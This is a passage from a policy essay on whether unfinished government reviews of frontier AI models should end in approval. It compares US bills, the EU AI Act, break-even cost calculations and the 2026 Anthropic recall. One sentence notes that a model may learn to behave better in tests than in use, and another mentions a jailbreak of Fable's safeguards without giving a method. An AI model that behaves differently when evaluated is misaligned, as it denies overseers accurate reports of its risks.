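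On 23 July six representatives introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). By then the sponsors had moved the first decision from a judge to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill went to two House committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925*). The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill fast for Congress on any subject.

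The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does not require approval before release. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places more duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years have the heaviest duties. They must hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the expected benefits of their models outweigh the catastrophic risks.

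The evaluator reports at least every six months. The bill does not tie these reports to releases, so a developer could release a new model a week after one report and months before the next. But the evaluator must send an extra report within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official in the Commerce Department, can demand an assessment at any time.

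The deadlines for setting up this system are less strict. The under secretary has 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators, but the bill sets no penalty for missing that deadline. The largest developers then have a year to hire an evaluator, starting from the day the under secretary first licenses one with capacity for the work. Compulsory assessments might start about 18 months after the bill became law if the government acted on time, but they would never start if the under secretary licensed nobody. Unlike a delay in drug licensing, which keeps drugs off the market, a delay in licensing evaluators would postpone the assessments while the models stayed on the market.

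Funding is another weak point. Large developers would pay an annual fee, but it would cover only the cost of registering them. Unlike the FDA's user fees, it would not pay for the officials who do the main work, which here is preparing a case against a dangerous model.

The bill also limits lawsuits against the evaluators. If a model that an evaluator has assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the evaluator only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade cautious firms to become evaluators. But the only penalty for a careless evaluator would be losing its licence. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models the evaluator approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

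### Orders that expire

If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce may order the developer to stop training it, using it internally or offering it to others. The secretary can also issue a narrower order, such as one that bars certain users or requires a particular safeguard. The harm threshold is the same as in Anthropic's draft, but the list of causes also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each by a model would not meet the property threshold, even though they would total $2 billion.

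The secretary usually starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip that step if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. The table follows one order in which the developer and the secretary both take all the time allowed.

| Day | What happens |
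|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must comply |
| 3 | The secretary must have told the relevant committees of Congress |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing, on the last day it can |
| 40 | The secretary must rule on the hearing |
| 44 | The secretary issues a final order, just before the provisional one lapses on day 45 |
| 134 | The final order lapses, unless the secretary renews it |

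A developer can shorten this by asking for the hearing on day one. The secretary must then rule by day 31, and the provisional order ends seven days after the ruling. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

If the government misses these dates, the secretary can lose the power to stop a dangerous model with a provisional order. Once a developer has asked for a hearing in time, the secretary cannot issue a final order without first ruling on it. If day 45 passes without a ruling, the provisional order lapses. The secretary cannot then issue another one against the same use of the model unless the facts have materially changed, even if the model is still just as dangerous.

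The sponsors had a good reason to include an expiry date, because without one the secretary could make a temporary order permanent by repeatedly asking for another month of tests. Under the July text, the secretary must make a new written finding every 90 days to keep a model off the market. Each finding can rest on the same facts as the last, so a final order could continue for years with about four findings a year for each model.

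The secretary alone decides whether to grant or refuse permission. The secretary must consult the under secretary, who runs the evaluation system, but does not need that official's agreement. A politically appointed cabinet member could therefore overrule the government's main technical office, either to grant permission or to refuse it. If the secretary has published methods for judging the risk, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. The bill does not require the secretary to publish any methods, so a secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing them.

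### One court and one route

The July text has some of the tightest limits on lawsuits of any of these proposals. No court can review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear a challenge. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge must set a timetable within ten days and can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit.

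These limits restrict the developer, whereas the new limits on lawsuits over pipelines and wind farms mostly restrict objectors. A developer could lose 45 days of sales without a judge reviewing the evidence. In return, it gets a fast hearing inside the department and a guarantee that the first order cannot last indefinitely. Free-speech law might require stronger protections if releasing a model counts as speech.

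The most striking clause would bar any federal agency or official, "including the President", from restricting a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through such an order. A developer could sue over any other restriction based on that ground. The clause would probably cover an export control that officials imposed mainly because a model could cause a catastrophe. It might not cover one they justified by competition with China, or a request that a company accepted, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Officials could still make requests, but a company that refused would know that the government could restrict its model on that ground only through an order.

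The procedure is also less public than the others in the bill. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions, but does not have to publish a provisional order. The government could therefore stop a model for six weeks without the public knowing, although Congress would know.

Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe it, this version keeps the private evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models, and has no binding federal safety standards. It drops an important part of the July text that would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, including any requirement that a developer get approval before release. The revised bill therefore does not override stronger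 state laws.

Bullock had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. In September a draft by Senate negotiators still combined a power to block unsafe models with such an override, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December all three leading proposals had dropped the override. This leaves room for more veto points, since a developer with federal clearance could still need a state's approval if a state required it. State laws could also still provide a check if the federal secretary were lax.

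### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three leading proposals to US drug regulation. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on private evaluators rather than direct government testing.

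Under MONITOR, developers would wait first for the evaluator to finish its work and then for the regulator, which relies on that work. A 60-day limit for the regulator would do little to prevent long delays if evaluators had a six-month backlog.

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced an earlier American licensing proposal, S.5616, in December 2024. It died about two weeks later, when that Congress ended. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models. Its opening provisions stated that the government should address extreme risks from advanced AI, but should not let new requirements shut out new companies. The concern about new companies applies to any approval system, because a large developer can keep paying lawyers and testers through a six-month wait, while a new company may run out of money.

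Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would instead work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline in November and released the draft text on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three proposals.

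Embedded evaluators could save a lot of time, because they would have watched the model's training and would already know much of what an application would contain. The developer would also gain little by holding back an awkward test result until late in the review. But evaluators who spend every day in a company's offices may come to see its problems the way its staff do, so the government would probably need to rotate them.

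SAFE would also let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them, which none of the older procedures attempts. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The agency would supervise these limits, and Congress would not have to vote on each increase, whereas Finland's parliament did for its waste repository.

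Most of these measures would start 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim calls the draft's biggest problem. The secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, so in the meantime the secretary could halt a model but would have little of the testing system meant to show which models to halt. In her office's 2026 press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes that power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." She also promises civil penalties and calls the proposal a floor on which states can build.

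None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Thirty days in Europe

The clearest example of default approval in AI law is Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It lets companies test certain high-risk systems on real people before the systems meet all the act's requirements. These systems include software for sorting job applicants, marking exams, assessing credit or deciding on social benefits. A company must send a testing plan to the authority in the country where it wants to run the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved. The article does not deal with the release of frontier models.

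However, if a member state's law does not allow tacit approval, the company still needs explicit authorization. When the authority does not respond, the same test can therefore be allowed in one member state and forbidden in another.

Article 60 has many of the features that make default approval safer for early drug trials. A test can normally last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw without giving a reason. It must be possible to reverse or ignore the system's decisions, so a rejected job applicant, for instance, can have the rejection set aside. The company must report serious incidents, and the authority can inspect without warning and halt the test.

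An understaffed authority can still avoid approving a plan it has not read, by refusing it on day 29 or asking the company to withdraw and resubmit it.

The general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT fall under a separate part of the act. A developer whose model passes a threshold of computing power must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but does not need the Commission's approval to release it. By contrast, developers need permission before they test exam-marking software.

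### Deadlines for reviewing and deadlines for stopping

The existing rules and the proposals with known time limits differ in what runs out.

| Rule or proposal | What has a time limit | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | The voluntary review | The developer may release the model, as it could all along |
| US export licensing | The Commerce Department's decision | The application should go to the president |
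| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI's evaluation | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's framework, one option | A provisional order against a model | The order lapses unless it survives review |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An emergency order against a model | The order lapses, and the developer may resume |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | The authority's answer on a test | The test may start, if national law allows tacit approval |

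A review deadline makes officials examine every application, or at least decide to let it proceed, while an expiry date on an emergency order affects only the models they have already chosen to stop. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, but the bill sets no deadline for the secretary to respond and does not require a response.

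Suppose evaluators refer four models in the same week, and the Commerce Department can prepare two full cases a month. If every model needed approval, the department would clear or refuse two in the first month, and the developers of the other two would wait. Under the July text, the secretary could stop all four at once with provisional orders. But the department could prepare only three cases in 45 days, so the fourth order would lapse, and the secretary could not repeat it on the same facts. If the secretary never acted on one of the referrals, that model would stay available even though no one had decided that it should.

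Outsiders could do little about this, because the bill allows the secretary to issue an order but doesn't require it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A developer who receives an emergency order gets a hearing within weeks and can then go to court, but a person who thinks the secretary should have issued an order would probably get neither a hearing nor court review.

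Congress could correct much of this imbalance by requiring the secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days and to give reasons for taking no action on a model. There would then be a record of who decided not to act and when, though this would not guarantee a good decision.

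## Should an unfinished review of a dangerous AI model end in approval?

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a frontier model if CAISI, the government's evaluator, missed its deadline. The MONITOR Act would make the developer keep waiting. Either rule will sometimes produce the wrong result, by allowing the release of a dangerous model or delaying a safe one. Which rule is better depends on how likely the unfinished review was to end in refusal and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

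### The break-even point

Let *p* be the chance that a full review would refuse the model. *L* is the average loss if the developer releases such a model, and *D* is the loss from further delaying a model that would have passed.

If silence counts as approval, the expected loss is *pL*, because the rule does harm only when the authority would have refused the model. If the model stays forbidden, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D*, because the wait is wasted only when the model would have passed. Default approval is therefore the better rule only if

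*pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*

Adding *pD* to both sides gives *p*(*D* + *L*) < *D*, so the condition becomes

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Suppose a needless delay to a house extension costs the owner $10,000, and a bad extension does $20,000 of damage to the neighbours. A planning office that runs out of time can let the work go ahead unless the chance that it would have refused is above the break-even point of 10,000/30,000, or 33 percent.

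For a frontier model, the delay might cost $2 billion and a wrongful release $1 trillion. Default approval would then make sense only if fewer than about one in 500 undecided models were dangerous (the break-even point is 2/1,002, or about 0.2 percent).

These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The trillion dollars is an average, so it could represent a one-in-ten chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and no harm otherwise. It also includes a dollar value for deaths, which many people would reject. But when *L* is much larger than *D*, the break-even point is roughly the ratio between them, so it is easy to see how changing either figure would move it.

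| Case | *D* | *L* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| House extension | $10,000 | $20,000 | 33% |
| Frontier model that nobody can recall | $2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| Same model, but a foreign rival would cause half the harm anyway | $2 billion | $500 billion | 0.4% |
| Same model, but users lose far more from the delay | $20 billion | $1 trillion | 2% |
| Same model, but a recall would prevent 90% of the harm | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2% |
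| Same model, but a recall would prevent 99% of the harm | $2 billion | $10 billion | 17% |

Foreign rivals matter because *L* should include only the harm that holding the model back would prevent. If a foreign developer is about to release an equally dangerous model, a delay at home prevents less harm. Developers have good reason to exaggerate how close foreign rivals are, so an authority should ask for evidence that the foreign model exists.

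*D* includes the benefits users forgo as well as the developer's lost sales. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help hospitals and banks fix theirs, and they stay exposed while they wait. *D* also grows with time. If a month's delay costs $2 billion and the authority needs a year, *D* becomes $24 billion and the break-even point rises to 2.3 percent. A slow authority therefore strengthens the case for letting developers go ahead without waiting for its decision.

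The largest change in the table comes from being able to reverse a release. The right default for the same model could therefore depend on whether the developer plans to run it on its own computers or publish the weights.

### Late reviews contain more dangerous models

If dangerous models tend to take longer to review, *p* is higher for an unfinished review than for models overall. An authority that has refused only 2 percent of models would then be wrong to use that figure as *p* for an unfinished review.

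Dangerous models can take longer to review because reviewers who find something alarming repeat the test, call in specialists and argue about the result. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous. If 60 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones miss the deadline, 12 dangerous models and 98 safe ones will still be under review when it arrives. About 11 percent of the late models would then be dangerous, more than five times the 2 percent share among all models.

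An 11 percent chance of danger would still be well below the break-even point for the house extension, but it is more than 50 times the break-even point for the frontier model. Approving a late model would cost $109 billion on average, while waiting would cost $1.8 billion. The avoidable loss doesn't need to be a trillion dollars for waiting to be better. If delay costs $2 billion, waiting is better whenever the avoidable loss is more than about $16 billion.

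The size of the selection effect depends on why reviews run late. If the authority has too few staff, reviews of dangerous and safe models may run late equally often, and *p* stays at 2 percent. If officials also delay half of the safe models for political reasons, the late group contains 490 safe models and 12 dangerous ones, or 2.4 percent. A late review is a useful warning only if the authority normally finishes on time. Even so, both percentages are at least ten times the break-even point for a frontier model that nobody can recall.

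Default approval could raise the share of dangerous models among those whose reviews run late, because a developer that suspects its model will fail has a reason to answer questions slowly. If 90 percent of dangerous models missed the deadline instead of 60 percent, they would make up almost 16 percent of the late group. Stopping the clock while officials wait for a developer's answer removes most of the incentive to delay, though it also gives officials a way to avoid the deadline.

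### When the evaluator is too busy

The Institute for Security and Technology objects that automatic approval "inverts the usual precautionary logic", because it lets developers release a model when the regulator is too busy to check it.

CAISI could often fail to finish a review in time. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. More money would help, but the institute expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them far more. CAISI would also need secure computers for classified tests.

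OpenAI answers that developers would still have to publish the evaluator's findings and could still face lawsuits over severe harm. The institute accepts that this could work for most risks, but a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. Reporting rules also work poorly for published weights, since the developer cannot see what other people do with them.

The institute suggests funding the evaluator to match its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. It also concedes that OpenAI's design has the advantage of not placing a single government censor between a company and the public. The institute calls this a legitimate liberal value, though the design would also remove the system's only means of blocking a release outright.

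The precautionary argument is convincing for a new frontier model, but it doesn't apply to everything a developer might submit. Early drug trials start by default, and few people think that reckless. An AI authority could reasonably treat its own silence as approval of a small update to a model it has already cleared, if tests show no new dangerous capability. Both *p* and *L* would be low, and requiring a signature for every update would take staff time away from reviewing new models.

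### What officials can do with silence

The case for default approval starts with what officials stand to lose. If an official approves a model that helps someone attack a power grid, there will be hearings and the official will be named in the newspapers. If the official delays a harmless model, the developer and its customers bear the losses. The official's own *D* is therefore close to zero, and so is the official's break-even point. Waiting can be the sensible choice for the official even when releasing the model would be better for everyone else.

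Default refusal also lets officials stall a model they dislike by asking for another test, and then for a test of the fix. Under default approval, officials who want to block the model must refuse it before the deadline, and the developer can then challenge their reasons.

Critics of licensing also fear political control of releases, and the US government's actions in June 2026 are a good example. On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its new Mythos and Fable models or face licensing restrictions, according to an Axios report carried in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). The officials cited a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic had already completed pre-release testing with the government.

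Sexton writes that the order followed a call from another company, which had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials who took that call had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and received no such order, and Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after falling out with it over military work. The government later lifted the restrictions but did not explain why, or what had made the models safe.

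Anthropic objected that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, as Fortune (2026) reports, and that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If reviewers would refuse every model that somebody can jailbreak, *p* in the break-even calculation is close to 100 percent. But most of the refused models would be about as dangerous as models already on sale, so the average loss from releasing one would be much smaller. An authority therefore has to settle what it would refuse before anyone can say whether an unfinished review should end in approval.

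The Out of Control blog post *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* opposes formal licensing but considers the June order worse. It predicts that unexplained interventions would lead companies to delay new models, depriving the public of useful tools. It calls on Congress to pass a law with clear standards and transparent procedures.

The episode shows that officials can misuse power over releases, but default approval would not have prevented it. Anthropic had already finished its testing and released the models, so no application was pending when the government openly acted against them. Published grounds for a recall and quick access to a court would have helped Anthropic more than a deadline.

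GPT-5.6 is a closer fit, because OpenAI was waiting to launch it broadly. OpenAI began a limited launch on 26 June and had clearance for a broad one by 8 July, so this part of the wait lasted at most 12 days. Newsday (2026) reports that the executive order allows up to 30 days for vetting before release. A wait of that length is tolerable, but without a firm limit, a government annoyed with a company could make it last six months.

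Six months is a long time in AI development. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, admits that frontier models appear on a timescale of months while agencies such as the FDA can take years. A new drug can earn money for a decade, but a new model may be surpassed before a slow review ends, so a long delay can be as bad for the developer as a refusal. OpenAI's blueprint says reviews should not discourage iterative deployment, in which a developer releases improvements step by step. If every step risked an open-ended wait, developers might combine their changes into a few large releases, which would be harder to test.

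These arguments justify requiring the authority to decide by a deadline, but they are much weaker grounds for treating a missed deadline as approval. Lawmakers can press officials to decide on time in other ways, for example by cutting the authority's fee income when it is late or by letting the developer ask a judge to order a decision.

### Why a model is harder to review than a drug

Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of drug-review deadlines, has also examined whether drug regulation would work for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product and the regulator decides from the results whether the firm may take the next step. They argue that this works for drugs partly because of conditions that AI may not yet meet.

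One condition is a clearly defined product. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer can change a model after the review by training it further, and a customer can make it more capable by connecting it to other software. Data about a drug from thousands of patients can be pooled, but it is harder to know whether an incident with one version of a model is relevant to the next.

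Approval by silence is especially ambiguous for an AI model. An official who signs an authorization can specify the version, safeguards and permitted uses it covers. If the deadline passes without a decision, somebody must work out what the developer may now release. The safest reading is that silence covers only the exact version and safeguards in the application, but the developer may have changed both several times during the review, often because the reviewers asked.

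Another difficulty is that nobody knows how likely an AI disaster is. Drug regulators have decades of data on liver damage and know where to look for it. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance about AI: Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible disasters but cannot say how likely each one is, and deep ambiguity, in which they can't even complete the list. Tests tend to cover dangers that someone has already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, for instance, regulators' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn to behave better in tests than in use.

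The break-even formula can show how much confidence default approval would require, though it cannot supply the missing probabilities. To be 95 percent sure from experience alone that fewer than one in 500 late models is dangerous, an authority would need to see about 1,500 of them released and find none dangerous. At 20 frontier models a year, that would take 75 years, even if every review ran late. Good tests could justify such confidence much sooner, but the authority doesn't yet have their results when a review is unfinished.

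The formula can also lead to too much caution. Carpenter and Ezell warn against the most naive worst-case rules, under which someone imagines the end of the world and the regulator responds with the tightest restriction available. They say any such exercise should also consider how people would probably respond to the danger. If an opponent of a model raises *L* to $100 trillion, the break-even point falls to 0.002 percent. No test is accurate enough to show that a model's risk is below that level, so the same reasoning could block a model even after it had passed a full review. It is better to try a range of losses and see whether the answer changes. In the example of late models, waiting is the better choice for any avoidable loss above $16 billion, which is much easier to defend than a claim about extinction.

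A third problem is that some of the risk comes before release. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and few people would want to steal it. But thieves may very much want the weights of a refused model, and the developer's own staff may already be using it. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval earlier, for a large training run, for some later modifications, or to operate a large data centre. Refusing a release does not prevent theft before the decision, so a calculation about release should leave that risk out of *L*, while a calculation about training should include it.

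Enforcement also gets harder when developers can work abroad, where rules may be weaker, and a small laboratory might not announce a new model. But training a frontier model has so far taken so much computing power that data-centre operators can often notice it, and a few large developers are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. The United States began regulating medicines in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, and added review before sale only in the 1930s, when science and a public crisis made it possible. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting duties and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this approach is weak because the worst AI disasters might leave people in a situation that is hard to escape.

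### One late application, five rules

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model through its own servers, and the law gives the authority 60 days to review it. On day 60, the tests for help with biological weapons are complete and show nothing alarming. The cyber tests are only half done, and in one the model broke into a practice network that no earlier model could enter. The staff don't yet know whether this was a fluke, and they want another 30 days.

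| Rule | What happens on day 60 | Who bears the error if the model is dangerous | Who bears the error if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default approval | The developer may release the model | The public, apart from what the developer can pay in damages | Nobody, since there is no further delay |
| Default refusal | The developer waits until the authority decides | Nobody outside the company, if the review finds the danger | The developer and its users, for as long as the review lasts |
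| One capped extension | The authority gets 30 more days | Depends on what silence means on day 90 | The developer and its users, for up to 30 days |
| Escalation to a named official | The official must sign a yes or a no | The public suffers the harm and the official takes the blame, if the answer is yes | The developer and its users, if the answer is no |
| Limited release with power of recall | Vetted customers get access | Those customers and anyone they can harm, until the recall | Everyone who is not on the list |

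Default approval puts the risk of an unfinished test on people who had no part in the review. Liability could shift some of that risk back to the developer. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, according to Hashim and colleagues. But a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for all of a $1 trillion disaster, and it may take risks because it will never have to cover the other half of the loss.

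The authority could still try to stop the model after day 60, but it would have to justify interrupting a product that people were using. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October shows how lawmakers can weight that decision against blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it, and the judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public (*D*). Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available (*L*). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on state laws, and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

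**Default refusal** gives the staff time to repeat the cyber test. If they finish by day 90 and find that the break-in was a fluke, the developer has lost a month. But the rule doesn't require them to finish by then. The developer's competitors may gain from every extra week, so they may have reason to send the authority more questions to investigate.

**One capped extension** gives the staff the 30 days they asked for and the developer a date when the wait will end. It works well when a review is late because of ordinary congestion. It is less useful for a difficult case, because the authority may still be undecided on day 90, and lawmakers then face the original question again with a riskier group of models. Of the 110 late models in the earlier example, suppose the extension settles 80 of the safe ones and six of the dangerous ones. That leaves 18 safe and six dangerous, so a quarter of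 the models still undecided on day 90 are dangerous. Approving them by silence then would be riskier than doing so on day 60. If the extension ends in refusal instead, the authority should have to state which test remains unfinished, so that the developer can contest the refusal or pay for the work.

**Escalation** makes one identifiable person responsible for the decision. In a partial precedent on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Anyone who disagreed knew he was responsible. But outsiders can't judge whether a decision is sound if the official who signs it doesn't give detailed reasons.

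The named official will know less about the model than the staff who tested it. A cautious official will refuse, and one under pressure from the White House may approve. It would help if the staff had to give the official a written estimate of the danger and of what another 30 days would reveal, and the official had to publish a version of it with the decision. The rule should also cover an official who signs nothing. A duty to sign is not enough, because the European Commission had a duty to decide on maize 1507 and avoided doing so for years. If the model stays forbidden until the official signs, the developer at least needs a fast way to get a judge to order a decision.

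**Limited release** can reduce both kinds of error. The developer might give 50 vetted organisations access to the model, keep it on its own servers and record how they use it. Sexton would give first access to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to repair their systems before attackers get anything similar. The developer earns some money, and the authority learns how the model behaves in real work while finishing the cyber tests.

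Limited release is better than waiting only if it greatly reduces the danger. This example assumes that it saves $1 billion, half the cost of the delay, and that *L* is $1 trillion. If 11 percent of late models are dangerous, the vetting, monitoring and recall must together prevent more than 99 percent of the expected loss. If only 2 percent are dangerous, about 95 percent is enough. A short list of hospitals and power companies with closely monitored access might meet that standard, but a list of 10,000 businesses, each with hundreds of employees, probably would not.

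A recall can be fast when the developer runs the model, as the 90-minute demand to Anthropic suggests. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). But switching off a model stops only future use. It does not repair a network that someone has already broken into or make a user forget how to produce a toxin. Somebody also has to notice the problem first. Even for drugs, follow-up after approval is often weak. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

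Recalls can also harm users they were not aimed at. The June order covered access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. A limited release therefore needs good identity checks, or an order aimed at a few people will cut off everyone. A cyber law expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* also feared that developers would stop cooperating with voluntary tests if the government could ignore the results and act anyway.

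Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes some protections against abuse of a recall power. The authority could act only on specified violations and would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike. Emergency restrictions would lapse unless a court upheld them, so a slow court could have the same effect as default approval. It would be safer to require the judge to rule before the restriction expires and, if the ruling is late, to keep a restriction on a plausibly catastrophic model in place until the judge rules.

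A limited release needs an end date as well. Otherwise the authority can restrict a safe model to 50 customers indefinitely, and those customers will have no reason to complain because they have an advantage over every competitor without access.

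## Would a faster procedure still express the public's consent?

All these rules for late reviews assume that someone has already agreed to let developers build such a system if it passes. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence open letter from October 2025, challenges that assumption. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". An accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 71,000 people have signed the letter, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

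### What the Statement leaves open

A law based on the Statement would have to specify who decides whether the two conditions hold, on what evidence and by when, and whether anyone can reopen the decision, none of which the Statement specifies.

The original statement calls for agreement that development *will* be safe, which is a prediction about what actual developers will do. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed it, restates the conditions in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* as consensus that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, and "widespread public consent". A proof that a safe design exists would meet Browne's safety condition but might not meet the original one, because a hurried developer could use a different design.

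The institute left these details out on purpose. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, defended the choice in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball (Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He argued that experts worked out the legal definitions of child pornography only after people had agreed that the law should forbid it. He called the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature", meant to create political will that others could turn into law.

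In the debate, Tegmark said a developer would have to persuade independent experts, with no money at stake, that the harms were small enough to accept. Tegmark's model is the nuclear industry, where a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it starts building. If a developer couldn't make its case, the experts would tell it, "Come back when you can." This proposal identifies who decides and on what kind of evidence, but it sets no date and no limit on new attempts. It also covers only the first condition, because the experts would weigh benefits and harms on the public's behalf without anyone asking the public.

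*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one way the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. The institute believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

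The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes the Statement in its findings. It would halt work on new and upgraded AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions, including federal approval of AI products before release and policies to prevent job losses. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced another bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new regulator had rules in place (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

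| Proposal | Who could lift the ban | On what evidence | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Statement | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | No date |
| Tegmark's account | Independent experts | The developer's own risk calculation | Whenever a developer applies |
| Scher and colleagues | A council led by the United States and China | A solution to the main problems of controlling such systems | Possibly decades |
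| Data centre moratorium | Congress, by passing a law | New laws that meet the listed conditions | No date |
| Sanders and Casar | Nobody | None | Never |

Only the data centre bill gives the decision to an elected body, and it doesn't require that body to vote. A later Congress could also repeal the whole moratorium without meeting any of the bill's conditions.

### Thirty, 64 or 95 percent

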